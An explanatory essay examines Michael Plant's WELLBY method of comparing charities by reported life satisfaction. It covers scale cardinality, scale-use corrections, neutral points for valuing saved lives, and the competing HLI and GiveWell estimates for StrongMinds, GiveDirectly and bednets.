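# Michael Plant's subjective-wellbeing approach to comparing causes, and its bearing on longtermism

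## What Plant proposes: judging good works by reported wellbeing

Michael Plant is a philosopher who studies what happiness is, how to measure it, and how donors could produce more of it. He is a research fellow at the University of Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre. In 2019 he founded the Happier Lives Institute (HLI), a non-profit that compares charities by how much they improve people's own ratings of their lives. According to his HLI biography, his doctoral supervisors at Oxford were Peter Singer, the utilitarian known for his arguments about global poverty and animal suffering, and Hilary Greaves, who works on population ethics. He had earlier worked as a parliamentary researcher and built a happiness-tracking app. He was also once Singer's research assistant, according to the Wellbeing Research Centre.

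The doctorate was about effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. *Doing Good Badly?* (Plant, 2019) gave the movement's top priorities as helping the world's poorest people, preventing global catastrophes such as nuclear war or rogue artificial intelligence, and ending factory farming. Plant noticed that Singer and William MacAskill, two of the movement's leading authors, compared ways of helping people by income and measures of health, although both seemed to hold that wellbeing consists in happiness. Neither used the surveys in which psychologists and economists ask people how happy they are. Plant set up HLI to make such comparisons using those surveys.

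### The unit

Researchers call the answers to such surveys subjective wellbeing: how people say they feel, or how satisfied they say they are with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The commonest question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", where 0 means not at all and 10 means completely. HLI turns the answers into a quantity, the wellbeing-adjusted life year or WELLBY. One WELLBY, in the definition given by the Happier Lives Institute's *The WELLBY*, is a gain of one point on a 0–10 scale, for one person, for one year. A programme's total is points times people times years:

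0.5 points × 10 people × 2 years = 10 WELLBYs

A programme that lifted a single person by 5 points for 2 years would also score 10, because the sum doesn't depend on how the gain is spread. Adding points this way makes sense only if a point represents the same amount of wellbeing for different people and at different levels of the scale, which some researchers doubt.

Social scientists had proposed the WELLBY before Plant adopted it, and the British Treasury published guidance on appraising policies by wellbeing in July 2021. According to the OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom*, officials using the Treasury's method estimate a policy's effect on life satisfaction and convert it into WELLBYs to put a money value on it. Plant applied this kind of analysis to charities. HLI's staff know of no wellbeing analysis of charities earlier than the one in his thesis.

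### The argument

The case starts from the claim that wellbeing is what ultimately matters, or at least much of what matters. Staff of the Happier Lives Institute presented this claim to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in August 2022, using the three theories of wellbeing that philosophers usually discuss. On these theories, a life goes well if it contains pleasant experiences, if the person gets what they want, or if it contains certain goods such as knowledge, love and achievement. Money and health are not on this list. People want money for what it brings, so a charity that raises incomes does good to the extent that the extra income makes lives go better.

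Plant also claims that people's own ratings track their wellbeing better than their income or health does, and he sets out the evidence in *The measurement of wellbeing* (2019). When researchers ask the same people about their life satisfaction twice within a fortnight, the answers correlate at roughly 0.5 to 0.7. People who report high scores smile more often, and their friends rate them as happier. In a Finnish study, low scores predicted suicide 20 years later. Researchers have no outside measure of happiness to check the scores against. Correlations of this size also leave a good deal of noise in one person's answer, though the noise matters less in an average over hundreds of people.

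If both claims hold, someone who wants to do the most good should compare causes by their effect on reported wellbeing. Suppose a doubling of income and some gain in personal freedom each raise a person's life satisfaction by half a point for a year. Each is then worth 0.5 WELLBYs per person, so the two can be compared without deciding in the abstract how much money freedom is worth.

Plant explains the appeal of measuring wellbeing with an analogy. Two people may disagree about which of two oddly shaped jars holds more water, but this is a question of fact, and the sensible way to settle it is to measure. Whether the fuller jar is better is a question of value. Plant thinks it is likewise a question of fact whether curing a particular illness or relieving a given amount of poverty adds more wellbeing, and that evaluators have been answering it by judgment instead of measuring.

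### DALYs and moral weights

In global health the standard unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death, illness or disability. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is similar but counts health gained. Both use people's judgements to put a number on how bad each condition is. For QALYs, interviewers describe an illness to members of the public and ask how many years of healthy life would be worth as much as ten years with it. If someone answers eight and a half, a year with the illness counts as 0.85 of a healthy year.

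Sources differ on where DALY weights come from. HLI's staff wrote in 2022 that they come from the general population's judgements of short descriptions of diseases. *About This Workshop*, published by The Unjournal, a group that commissions public evaluations of research, traces them to surveys of health professionals. Doctors have watched patients live with a condition, but on either account most of the raters are imagining what it is like to have it.

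DALYs also cover only health. To compare a malaria programme with a cash grant, an evaluator needs an exchange rate between health and income, called a moral weight. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Singer and MacAskill drew their recommendations, measures the value of saving a young child's life in years of doubled consumption for one person. In 2022 it valued preventing the death of a child under five from malaria at about 117 such years. It took 60% of its weights from a survey of some 80 donors, 30% from a survey of about 2,000 very poor people in Kenya and Ghana, and 10% from the opinions of its staff.

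Plant objects that people read the results as facts. If an evaluator reports that a health programme does 76 times as much good as handing out cash, that figure depends on somebody's opinion of how much income a year of health is worth, and a reader can reject that opinion without making a mistake. Comparing two programmes that both raise incomes doesn't require such an opinion.

In his 2019 report, Plant also worries that a single moral weight mixes opinions about value with guesses about fact. How bad it is to die at age two is partly a moral question, while how much happier a doubled income makes a farmer is a factual one that a survey could answer. Two people who give GiveWell different weights cannot tell whether they disagree about value or fact. Reported wellbeing would replace the guess about the farmer but would not settle the moral question about death, so comparisons between saving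 lives and improving them would still depend on a value judgement.

### How well people imagine conditions they have not had

Plant's most striking evidence that these guesses are inaccurate comes from a 2012 study by Dolan and Metcalfe. Subjects said they would give up about 15% of their remaining lives to be cured of "some difficulty walking", and about the same to be cured of "moderate anxiety or depression". But when people reported on their own lives, anxiety or depression was associated with a loss of life satisfaction 10 times as large as the loss associated with difficulty walking, and a loss of daily mood 18 times as large.

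Plant gave the psychologists' explanation in an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Beyond saving lives* (2025). People usually know whether an event will be good or bad for them, but they overestimate how strongly and how long they will feel it. When they imagine having a bad leg, they think of little else and forget that they would get used to it. Depression is harder to get used to because it continues to affect the sufferer's experience.

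The tenfold gap is correlational, and part of the association is close to automatic because a question about depression overlaps with a question about mood. It also concerns QALYs. Plant knew of no study that compared DALYs directly with reported wellbeing, though he expected them to have the same fault. Other research on health valuation mostly agrees with him about the direction of the error. People who have experienced poor health tend to rate it as less bad than the general public does, according to *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, and there is some evidence of the reverse for mental health. However, *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* cites one meta-analysis that found no significant difference between patients and the public, and a later, larger one that did.

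Some writers see patients' adaptation as a reason to trust the public instead. *Whom should we ask?*, a 2020 systematic review, collects their arguments, including the case of the happy slave. A slave may be content, and may even prefer slavery to freedom, and still have interests that slavery damages. The objection is to the idea that only feelings count, and better surveys would not answer it, because the slave already reports his feelings accurately.

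### Whether wellbeing is all that matters

Plant thinks happiness is the only thing good in itself. The Happier Lives Institute announced the same belief when it launched in June 2019. It said that wellbeing consists in happiness, meaning a positive balance of enjoyment over suffering, and that wealth, health, justice and equality are valuable only to the extent that they make people happier.

Many people value things other than happiness. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Plant for the 2025 podcast, said that when his team asks people what they value for its own sake, happiness is among the most common answers. Believing what is true, having agency over one's choices and not harming others come up as often or sometimes more often. Plant replied that people may say they value truth for itself, but he finds it more plausible to treat truth as a means to something else. Greenberg suggested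 that the evidence that people value truth for itself would be stronger if they gave up some happiness to get more of it. Plant agreed, without much enthusiasm.

Plant has another answer that does not depend on winning this argument. He wrote in 2019 that someone who values both happiness and autonomy would need a separate measure of autonomy and a rate for converting one into the other. Wellbeing would still be part of the calculation, since almost nobody thinks misery is irrelevant. This is a fair reply, but the conversion rate is a moral weight, so his method avoids trade-offs between different goods only if wellbeing is accepted as the sole good. People who reject that view still have to make these trade-offs, though among fewer goods. Equality raises a similar difficulty, because anyone who thinks a point matters more when it goes to someone at 2 than to someone at 8 will have to weight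 the points differently before adding them up.

### Happiness and life satisfaction

Plant's position also fits awkwardly with the available data. If wellbeing is happiness, as he holds, researchers should measure how people feel from moment to moment. The best method he knows of is experience sampling, in which a phone prompts people to record their feelings during the day. An easier substitute, the day reconstruction method, has people rate each part of the previous day, which takes about 40 minutes. The life-satisfaction question takes about 30 seconds, so researchers have collected far more data on life satisfaction. Most of HLI's work relies on that data, supplemented by mental-health questionnaires.

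Life satisfaction is a judgement, and it can differ from how people feel. Deaton and Stone, whom Plant quotes, reported in 2013 that people's moods do not vary with their education and rise with income only up to a threshold, while their evaluations of their lives keep rising with both. A programme that kept children in school could therefore look better when judged by life satisfaction than by mood.

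In *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, Plant (2025) argues that wellbeing cannot consist in life satisfaction. He rejects the theory that a person's life goes well exactly to the extent that they judge it to. He thinks this is a form of desire theory, since people can only judge their lives as a whole against how they want them to go. He then raises two objections.

One problem is that the theory lets wellbeing change on a whim. Someone might decide one day that all that matters is having studied some philosophy, which they have, and the next day that all that matters is being King of England, which they are not. On the theory, their wellbeing drops from the maximum to the minimum overnight, although nothing else in their life has changed. A defender might insist that only sincere beliefs count. Plant answers with the example of a gay man from a religious family who cannot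 shake off the belief that homosexuality is wrong, and wishes he could. The sincerity rule implies that this man's life is going badly because of a belief he does not want.

His other objection is that the theory implies too few beings have wellbeing. Infants, many animals and some people with cognitive disabilities cannot form a view of their lives as a whole, so on this theory nothing could be good or bad for them, and setting fire to a dog would not make the dog worse off. A defender can reply that happiness also counts, at least for creatures that cannot judge their lives. But then something can be good for a creature whether or not it thinks so, which conflicts with the theory's original appeal, that each person decides what makes their own life go well.

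Plant reconciles this with HLI's practice by separating what wellbeing is from which survey is most useful at present. Life satisfaction can be evidence of happiness even if the two are different things. People probably consult how they feel when asked how satisfied they are, which fits the correlation of 0.67 that Greenberg cited between life satisfaction and happiness at the moment of asking. Plant recommends using life-satisfaction scores for now while looking for better measures, and calls the claim that they are a good proxy for happiness tentative.

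The position is consistent, but it leaves open the empirical question of whether measuring life satisfaction would favour different causes from measuring feelings. Plant called research on this urgent in 2019, and in 2025 he still knew of no analysis that had tested it. Better measures of feeling might also narrow the method's appeal. People can take freedom or achievement into account when they rate their whole lives, so those who value such things have some reason to accept life satisfaction as a measure, and less reason to accept a record of moods.

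### Terms from population ethics

Plant notes that deciding what is good and how to add it up is enough to rank outcomes only if the same people exist in each. To compare outcomes in which different people exist, we must also decide whose wellbeing counts: people alive now, people who will exist whatever we do, or everyone who might exist.

On the total view, or totalism, an outcome is better the larger its sum of wellbeing, so adding happy lives is good. On person-affecting views, what matters is the wellbeing of people who exist or will exist anyway, and creating happy people has no value in itself. Plant's thesis, following the philosopher Jan Narveson, describes the contrast as one between making people happy and making happy people. Suppose a policy leaves everyone now alive exactly as well off as before and causes a million extra happy people to be born next century. This is an improvement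 on the total view but not on person-affecting views.

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Many of its supporters work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

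## Can happiness scores be added up and compared?

Adding up WELLBYs assumes that one point on the scale is the same amount of wellbeing for everyone and at every level. Researchers call this cardinality. Psychologists mostly accept it, but many economists distrust it. Their distrust goes back to the early twentieth century, when Lionel Robbins thought that economists could not measure people's feelings and did not need to. Plant has tentatively defended the assumption in two papers.

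### What cardinality requires

Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, compares a happiness scale to a measuring stick and gives four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Feelings come in amounts. Otherwise there is nothing for a stick to measure.
2. Reports track feelings in equal steps, so that going from 2 to 3 is the same change as going from 6 to 7. The stick is straight.
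3. Each person uses the same scale over time. The stick keeps its length.
4. Different people use the same scale as each other. Their sticks are equally long.

In *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, Plant (2024) assumes the first condition, calls the second "linearity" and groups the other two as "comparability".

Adding up gains in happiness requires only that a point be the same size for everyone, which Plant calls minimal cardinality. Saying that the English are happier than the Americans also requires that a 7 stand for the same level of happiness in both countries. If people in one country score themselves a point higher than equally happy people in the other, comparing the two averages is misleading. Measured gains are unaffected, because the extra point cancels out when researchers subtract the score before a programme from the score after it.

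Plant bases his case for the first condition on how people ordinarily talk. It makes sense to say that a bath of sulphuric acid would feel at least twice as bad as a stubbed toe, which would be nonsense if pains could only be ranked. Nobody can say exactly how many times worse the acid would be, but there can still be an answer, just as there is an answer to how many times heavier Everest is than Mont Blanc, even though most people don't know it.

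### A matter of degree

Scores might be so close to cardinal that treating them as cardinal changes no practical conclusion, so in his 2024 paper Plant asks how far from cardinal they are. He separates random errors (noise) from systematic ones (bias). If one person says 7 where most would say 6, and another says 5, errors like these cancel out in a large sample. But if Finns as a group use the scale differently from other people, surveying more Finns won't remove the bias.

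Extreme sceptics hold that happiness scores are only ordinal, so a higher number means more happiness but we cannot say how much more. Plant doubts that anyone believes we know this little. Between 96 and 99% of people answer wellbeing questions in household surveys, and their answers vary with income, employment and relationships in ways that make sense. Anyone who thinks that a person reporting 9 is probably happier than a person reporting 2 accepts that the numbers have some shared meaning.

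That leaves the view that scores are distorted to some extent, and Plant asks its supporters to say what the distortion is. Someone with no opinion about its direction should still treat a reported gap of one point as a gap of one point on average. Those who do have an opinion can correct the scores, for example by converting them if they think each point really stands for a doubling of happiness. This is a good reply to people who would discard the data, but it is less helpful to a donor, because uncertainty about scale use may leave the best guess unchanged and still make a ranking of charities much less secure.

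### How people might settle on one scale

Plant's most original argument is about how a sensible person would interpret the question "How happy are you, on a scale of 0 to 10?" Respondents have to decide how happy a 10 is and how far apart the points are, and they can't ask each other.

Plant begins with the philosopher Paul Grice, who saw conversation as cooperative. Speakers try to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as needed, and listeners interpret them on that basis. A colleague who hears "Get the door, will you?" understands it as a request to close the door, not to fetch it. By the same logic, a respondent who wants to be understood should use the scale as other people would.

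The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem of coordinating without communicating. Schelling asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not make contact. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. People choose such an answer because they expect others to choose it, and economists call it a Schelling point.

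Plant thinks the Schelling point for happiness scales is equal steps between realistic extremes. Equal steps are familiar from rulers and weighing scales, whereas steps can be unequal in endless ways. Someone who let each point stand for a doubling of happiness could not expect others to guess doubling rather than tripling. The extremes need to be realistic because happiness has no logical limit. If a 10 meant the greatest conceivable happiness, every human life would fall within a tiny part of the scale, and if it meant an ordinary good day, there would be no room for better ones. People know roughly how good and bad life gets from their own experience and from other people's stories. Plant thinks respondents pick up the convention as they learn the language, rather than by reasoning it out.

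The argument shows what it would be rational for people to do, but they may not do it. It is weakest on the end points of the scale, because "realistic extremes" could mean the happiest anyone can be or the happiest that particular person can be. Plant raised a version of this problem in 2020, when he considered that people might use their own best and worst moments so far. He cited a small study of American students who judged their happiness more by comparison with their own past than with other people.

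In a later pilot survey for the Happier Lives Institute, *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues (2023) asked 128 people in Britain 50 questions, including how they interpreted the life satisfaction scale. About 34% said that a 10 meant the most satisfied any human could be, and 42% said it meant the most satisfied they personally could become. Only 70% gave the same kind of answer for 0 as for 10. The difference between the two readings could matter for poor people. A woman who sees few prospects for herself might give her life an 8 on the personal reading and a 4 on the other. The two groups in the pilot had similar average scores, but the sample was too small to test whether the choice of reading affected them.

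Plant also argues that the best and worst feelings people can have are much the same everywhere, because people share a biology and experience love and bereavement in every society. He contrasts this with height, where a Dutchman and an Albanian would probably mean different things by "very tall". The argument works better for happiness than for life satisfaction. Biology may set the limits of joy and misery, but what counts as the best possible life depends partly on what a person has seen and hopes for.

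### Evidence on equal steps

The evidence is indirect, since nobody can check a reported 7 against the feeling itself. In a 2008 study by Andrew Oswald, people marked their height on a line running from "very short" to "very tall". The marks correlated at 0.8 with measured height, and the relationship was close to a straight line. Krueger and Schkade asked people about their feelings twice, a week apart, and found that answers moved by about the same amount at every level of the scale. If each point stood for a doubling of happiness, this pattern would require real swings in mood 32 times as large for people at 8 as for people at 3.

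Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested scale use more directly, using four methods on 1,268 people in Britain. They told half the sample to treat the steps as equal and compared their answers with the other half's. They also repeated Oswald's test for height, extended it to weight, and gave people sliders to show how far apart the points were for them. They scored each result from 0, for equal steps, to 1, for a scale on which a single step covers the whole range. The four methods gave scores between 0.105 and 0.151, a mild departure from equal steps. With the sliders, 42% of people reported equal steps, compared with 56% in HLI's pilot, which used a simpler question. But the methods gave different answers about which steps were longer, so an analyst would not know how to correct for the unevenness.

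Happiness scores can also be checked against behaviour. Kaiser and Lepinteur describe a 2022 study in which Kaiser and Oswald used single scores for satisfaction with a job, relationship, home or health to predict whether people would later change jobs, divorce, move house or go to hospital. In Britain, Germany and Australia, the probability changed by nearly the same amount with each point. The scores therefore help predict what people do, but the result is evidence of equal steps between points only if we assume that the chance of leaving rises in proportion to the underlying dissatisfaction.

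### Bond and Lang's reversals

The best-known attack on happiness scales is a 2019 paper by Bond and Lang, who showed that virtually any finding based on them can be reversed by changing the distances between points on the scale while keeping the points in the same order. Suppose two people in one town both report 5, and two people in another report 2 and 7. The first town has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. But if the step from 6 to 7 is really four times as large as the others, the person who reported 7 counts as 10, and the second town has the higher average, 6 against 5. Nothing in the answers rules this out. Bond and Lang add that happiness has no upper limit while the scale does, so one person who reports 10 could be vastly happier than another who reports the same.

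Plant replies that this argument is hypothetical. Bond and Lang show what would follow if people used very uneven steps, but offer no evidence that they do, and the studies above suggest that they don't. He also cites Kaiser and Vendrik, who concluded that reversals were impossible or implausible for almost all the variables of interest.

A larger check supports much of this reply. In the revised version of their paper, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) reproduced more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About 60% of the results can be reversed if any rescaling that keeps the scores in order is allowed, but about 25% can be if the steps between scores may be no more uneven than people's actual scale use suggests. In the 2025 version, almost none of the main results that were statistically significant at the 5% level could be reversed in this way.

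The sizes of effects were much less robust than their directions. The 2025 version reported that the effect of unemployment relative to income could vary by a factor of ten under plausible rescalings. The revised version says only that it can vary substantially. This variation is a bigger problem for Plant than Bond and Lang's reversals, because a donor choosing between therapy and cash usually believes that both help and wants to know which helps more, and by how much.

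### Scales that shift over time

Plant illustrates the next worry with Sam, a tennis player who rates his happiness 8 out of 10, has an accident that ends his playing, and a year later reports 8 again. Sam may have adapted and be as happy as before, or he may be less happy and now use 10 to mean a lower level of happiness than he used to. Researchers who study recovery from misfortune have mostly assumed that people like Sam have adapted.

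Plant thinks the way people's happiness scores recover after bad events supports comparing a person's scores over time. Scores return to normal after bereavement but not fully after disability or unemployment. If people generally redefined their scales after a shock, he argues, their scores should recover from all of these. This is suggestive, but people might redefine their scales after some events and not others.

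His other evidence is a study of how people remember their past satisfaction. Prati and Senik took members of a German panel who had reported their life satisfaction for years, showed them nine line drawings of how satisfaction might change over time, and asked which best matched their lives. On average, the drawings people chose resembled the scores they had given. If their scales had shifted, this match would require either memory errors that happened to offset the shift or a habit of recalling the past on their old scale. Plant finds it simpler to suppose that people's scales stay the same. However, people who were satisfied when they chose a drawing tended to remember having been more satisfied in the past than they had reported at the time.

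Kaiser examined a dataset in which about 6,000 of 75,000 people said that their lives had got better or worse while their scores moved the other way. Even when he assumed that shifting scales caused every inconsistency, higher income still went with higher wellbeing, and unemployment with lower wellbeing. Here too, he tested whether effects changed direction, not how much their size changed.

A critic of HLI argues in *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation* that the institute should correct for such shifts. In the post's invented example, a programme raises people's scores from 5 to 5.5, but afterwards they say their old 5 was a 3 by their present standards. The true gain is then 2.5 points, not 0.5. The critic notes that correcting for shifting scales might strengthen HLI's recommendations.

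### Differences between people and countries

Researchers often test whether groups use the scale differently by asking everyone to rate the satisfaction of imaginary people described in short vignettes. One describes John, a 63-year-old widower with heart problems, a modest income and ten grandchildren who visit. If everyone pictures John's life the same way, their ratings differ only because they use the scale differently, and researchers can subtract those differences.

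Angelini and colleagues made this adjustment in several European countries. Denmark fell from first place to third, and the average country moved by about 0.2 on a 5-point scale. In a study by Montgomery, women's average fell from 2.95 to 2.91 while men's stayed at 2.93, which reversed a tiny gap. Plant treats these as worst cases. Shifts of this size change the ranking of Europe's happy countries but are far too small to close the gap between Finland, at 7.8 out of 10, and Afghanistan, at 2.4.

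Plant also doubts that vignettes measure scale use at all. About 30% of Germans rated John satisfied or very satisfied, and 20% rated him dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Plant finds it easier to believe that they disagreed about John's life than that some of them use "satisfied" to mean what others mean by "dissatisfied". Better vignettes may help. In HLI's pilot, 78% of the people who saw Montgomery's three vignettes ranked them in the intended order, compared with all 64 people who saw HLI's own set, which gives more detail about how the characters feel.

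Plant prefers other evidence that people use similar scales. Immigrants to Canada from more than 100 countries report about the same life satisfaction as other Canadians, which suggests a common scale unless the immigrants adopted Canadian habits of answering. Income, corruption and social ties predict life satisfaction about equally strongly around the world, which suggests that scales are similar in length. He is also reassured that safe, rich countries rank at the top and poor, dangerous ones at the bottom. However, a plausible ranking is weak evidence about the size of a point, and the ranking depends on the question asked. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares the life-satisfaction question with one that asks people to place their lives on a ladder, and finds that the two rank countries differently.

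### Correcting for scale use

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, try to measure and remove these differences. They use calibration questions, in which everyone rates the same thing, such as a vignette or the darkness of a circle. From the answers they estimate how high each person tends to rate and how widely their ratings spread. They then estimate how much of the gap in reported satisfaction between groups, such as employed and unemployed people, comes from these habits, and remove that part. In a first sample of about 3,350 online workers, they found substantial differences in scale use that varied with demographic characteristics, so a larger sample would not average them out.

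Benjamin presented newer results, from about 10,000 Americans, at a workshop in March 2026. The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary* (2026) gives these associations with life satisfaction on a 0–100 scale:

| | Raw | Corrected | Increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of income | 3.65 | 5.93 | 62% |
| Being unemployed | −5.83 | −7.21 | 24% |
| Being married | 5.21 | 5.47 | 5% |

The directions are unchanged, but the figure for income grows much more than the other two. This matters because researchers put a money value on things by dividing their effect on satisfaction by the effect of income. Two of Benjamin's co-authors, Ori Heffetz and Miles Kimball, said that correction could change the value of avoiding unemployment by a factor of five. In the table, the ratio of unemployment to log income falls only from 1.6 to 1.2, so the fivefold change must come from a different calculation. The method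 also passed a test against objective facts. It raised the correlation between people's ratings of their height and their actual height from 0.49 to 0.60, and the correlation for weight from 0.23 to 0.51.

Caspar Kaiser, who reviewed the paper for The Unjournal, called it a major methodological innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples. At the workshop he described a trade-off between asking people to rate circles and asking them to rate vignettes. People probably see the same circle, but they may not rate it the way they rate their own lives. They are more likely to rate a vignette that way, but a poor person may imagine its missing details differently from a rich one. Benjamin replied that filling in details does no serious harm unless people ignore the vignette altogether.

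Kaiser's larger concern was that "we know nothing about interventions". The corrections come from surveys of people going about their lives, and nobody knows whether therapy or cash changes how recipients use the scale. A randomised trial doesn't solve this, because only the treated group has had the therapy that might change how people use the scale. Kaiser recommended adding calibration questions to trials, and said that two vignettes would be enough for Benjamin's method. He also said that DALYs, QALYs and doublings of income have similar problems, which people worry about less because the measures are older. Kaiser chairs HLI's board, but he was speaking for himself.

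Recipients might also give higher scores to please the researchers. Peter Hickman of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) called this one of his main doubts and said at the day's end that it was still unresolved. Kimball suggested detecting the effect by asking people in trials to rate something researchers can also measure, such as their height. Plant reminded the funders that HLI already makes the comparisons they were wondering how to make, but he allowed that those comparisons might be illusory.

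### How large a difference would matter

A scale point would have to represent more than twice as much feeling in group A as in group B for a donor to do more good with a 1-point gain in A than with a 2-point gain in B. Suppose a point represents 10 units of feeling in A and 5 in B. Both gains then add 10 units, although a count of WELLBYs makes the gain in B look twice as good.

Now suppose that, for the same money, one programme adds 4 points in B and another adds 1 point in A. The programme in B produces 20 units and the one in A produces 10, so B's lead is twofold rather than the fourfold lead the scores suggest. The programme in A would produce more only if a point in A were worth more than four times a point in B. If each group uses equal steps between points, the distance between the worst and best lives that people in A have in mind would have to be more than four times the distance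 in B.

The corrections in the table above are much smaller than this, but the fivefold change that Heffetz and Kimball reported for unemployment would be large enough to eliminate the lead if it applied to these two programmes. Smaller errors could also eliminate it in combination, because they multiply. If uneven steps, scales of different lengths and a wish to please the interviewer each inflated the lead by a factor of 1.6, together they would inflate it about 4.1 times. Two such errors would be enough to eliminate a twofold lead.

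Comparisons between similar populations are safer because a point is worth about the same in each. If therapy and cash both go to villagers in the same district who start with similar scores, and therapy adds 4 points where cash adds 1, then therapy does about four times as much good whatever a point is worth there, even if Danes use the scale differently. A programme that changes how its recipients use the scale would still distort the comparison.

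## What the measure says about therapy, cash and saving lives

Plant first used life satisfaction to compare therapy with cash in 2018. He chose StrongMinds, which ran talking-therapy groups for depressed women in Uganda, and GiveDirectly, which gave poor Kenyan farmers money with no conditions attached. He estimated that $1,000 bought about 8 points of life satisfaction, each lasting a year, through StrongMinds and about 2 through GiveDirectly.

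A study of GiveDirectly had found that recipients' life satisfaction was about 0.3 points higher some four months after the transfer. Plant assumed that the gain lasted a year and that all five people in a typical household shared it equally:

0.3 points × 5 people × 1 year = 1.5 points for $750, or 2 per $1,000

Nobody had measured what StrongMinds did for life satisfaction, so Plant inferred it from other evidence. He put the total gain at 0.8 points per woman, for instance 0.2 points a year for four years:

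0.2 points × 1 person × 4 years = 0.8 points for $102, or about 8 per $1,000

Plant counted the whole household for cash but only the patient for therapy, which favoured cash. Even so, therapy's fourfold lead depended on a figure that nobody had observed. If the true gain from therapy had been 0.2 points in total, the two charities would have tied.

Plant also left out the effect of cash on recipients' neighbours. One study had found that people became less satisfied when their neighbours received money, and that this loss outweighed the recipients' gains. A later study found no such harm. The omission mattered most for deworming charities, which GiveWell rated at 5.5 to 18.3 times as good as cash, mainly because dewormed children earn more as adults. On those ratings, deworming beat StrongMinds unless making some people richer makes others less happy.

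### The neutral point

To compare therapy with saving lives, Plant needed to know how much a year of life is worth in points. That depends on the neutral point, the score at which being alive is neither better nor worse for a person than not existing. His example was the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. GiveWell estimated that AMF prevented one death for about $3,500. Plant assumed that a saved child would live 60 more years at Kenya's average life satisfaction, 4.4 out of 10.

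| Neutral point | Gain per year of life | Gain over 60 years | Points per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 84 | 24 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 24 | 7 |
| 5 | −0.6 | −36 | −10 |

If the neutral point is 3, nets do three times as much good as therapy. If it is 4, they do slightly less good than therapy, and if it is 5, the middle of the scale, saving the child does harm. Life-satisfaction surveys don't include a question about which score is equivalent to being dead, so Plant had no data for choosing one. He suggested asking people directly, or finding the score at which people's good and bad moods balance.

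Surveys have since produced neutral points well below 4. The Happier Lives Institute's *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023) mentions 1.3, from 79 people in Britain, and 2.5, from unpublished work with about 1,800 people in the United States, Brazil and China. GiveWell uses 0.5, drawing on a survey that put the question to 70 people in Kenya and Ghana. A lower neutral point favours saving lives. HLI warns against treating any of these figures as settled.

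Multiplying by 60 years also assumes a particular view of why death is bad. According to deprivationism, death is as bad as the wellbeing it takes away, so the death of a small child is among the worst. The time-relative interest account (TRIA) discounts that loss when the person has only a weak psychological connection to their future self, as a baby does. Epicureans hold that death isn't bad for the person who dies, so on their view nets are valuable only for their other benefits, such as sparing families grief.

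Plant and his colleagues compared AMF and StrongMinds under these views in a 2022 report, *The elephant in the bednet*. Within what they considered reasonable, the results ranged from AMF being 1.3 times as cost-effective as StrongMinds to StrongMinds being 12 times as cost-effective as AMF. HLI took no position on which view was right. At The Unjournal's workshop in 2026, Plant was still saying that he had no solution for trading quality of life against saving lives.

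### StrongMinds at 77 WELLBYs per $1,000

The Happier Lives Institute (HLI) replaced Plant's rough figures with meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. In the first, HLI (2021) estimated that StrongMinds was 12 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 24.

Most therapy trials measure depression rather than life satisfaction, and they use different questionnaires. To compare the results, researchers convert them to standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. HLI then assumed that a fall of one standard deviation in depression was worth a rise of one standard deviation in life satisfaction, or 2.17 points.

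In 2022 HLI added spillovers, the effects on the rest of the household. It used three studies of families in which a child was ill or had been in a car accident, and concluded that every other household member gained 53% as much as the patient. With almost six people in a household, this multiplied the estimated benefit by 3.6, and nearly three quarters of it went to people who had not had therapy. HLI estimated that StrongMinds produced 77 WELLBYs per $1,000 and GiveDirectly 8. The Happier Lives Institute (2022) recommended StrongMinds as its charity for the year, judging it more cost-effective than cash, deworming pills and bednets "in almost all cases".

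Critics soon questioned the evidence. One complained in the forum post *StrongMinds should not be a top rated charity yet* that the charity had published follow-up data only for its earliest patients, despite promising more. James Snowden then found that HLI had misread one of the three spillover studies, in which the parents' depression had got worse. Correcting the mistake cut the spillover from 53% to 38% and the estimate from 77 WELLBYs to 62.

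### GiveWell's assessment

In March 2023 GiveWell published its own estimate, 17 WELLBYs per $1,000. It started from the same initial effect as HLI and changed almost everything else:

| | HLI, 2022 | GiveWell, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect just after therapy (standard deviations) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Discount for patients telling researchers what they want to hear | none | 20% |
| Further discount for publication bias | none | 15% |
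| Discount for running the programme at scale | none | 25% |
| Multiplier for how long the effect lasts | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| People in the household | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Gain to each other member, as a share of the patient's | 53% | 15% |
| Life-satisfaction points per standard deviation | 2.17 | 1.56 |
| Cost per patient | $170 | $105 |
| WELLBYs per $1,000 | 77 | 17 |

Publication bias arises because studies that find large effects are more likely to be published. HLI had already taken off about 10% for it, and GiveWell took off more. The spillover made the biggest difference. GiveWell thought that therapy for the mother of a seriously ill child would help that child more than StrongMinds' groups help an ordinary household.

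GiveWell called its discounts subjective and gave a range of 3 to 57 WELLBYs. Its best guess was still that therapy is about twice as cost-effective as cash. But GiveWell put AMF at 70 WELLBYs per $1,000, using deprivationism and a neutral point of 0.5, so StrongMinds was about a quarter as cost-effective as AMF.

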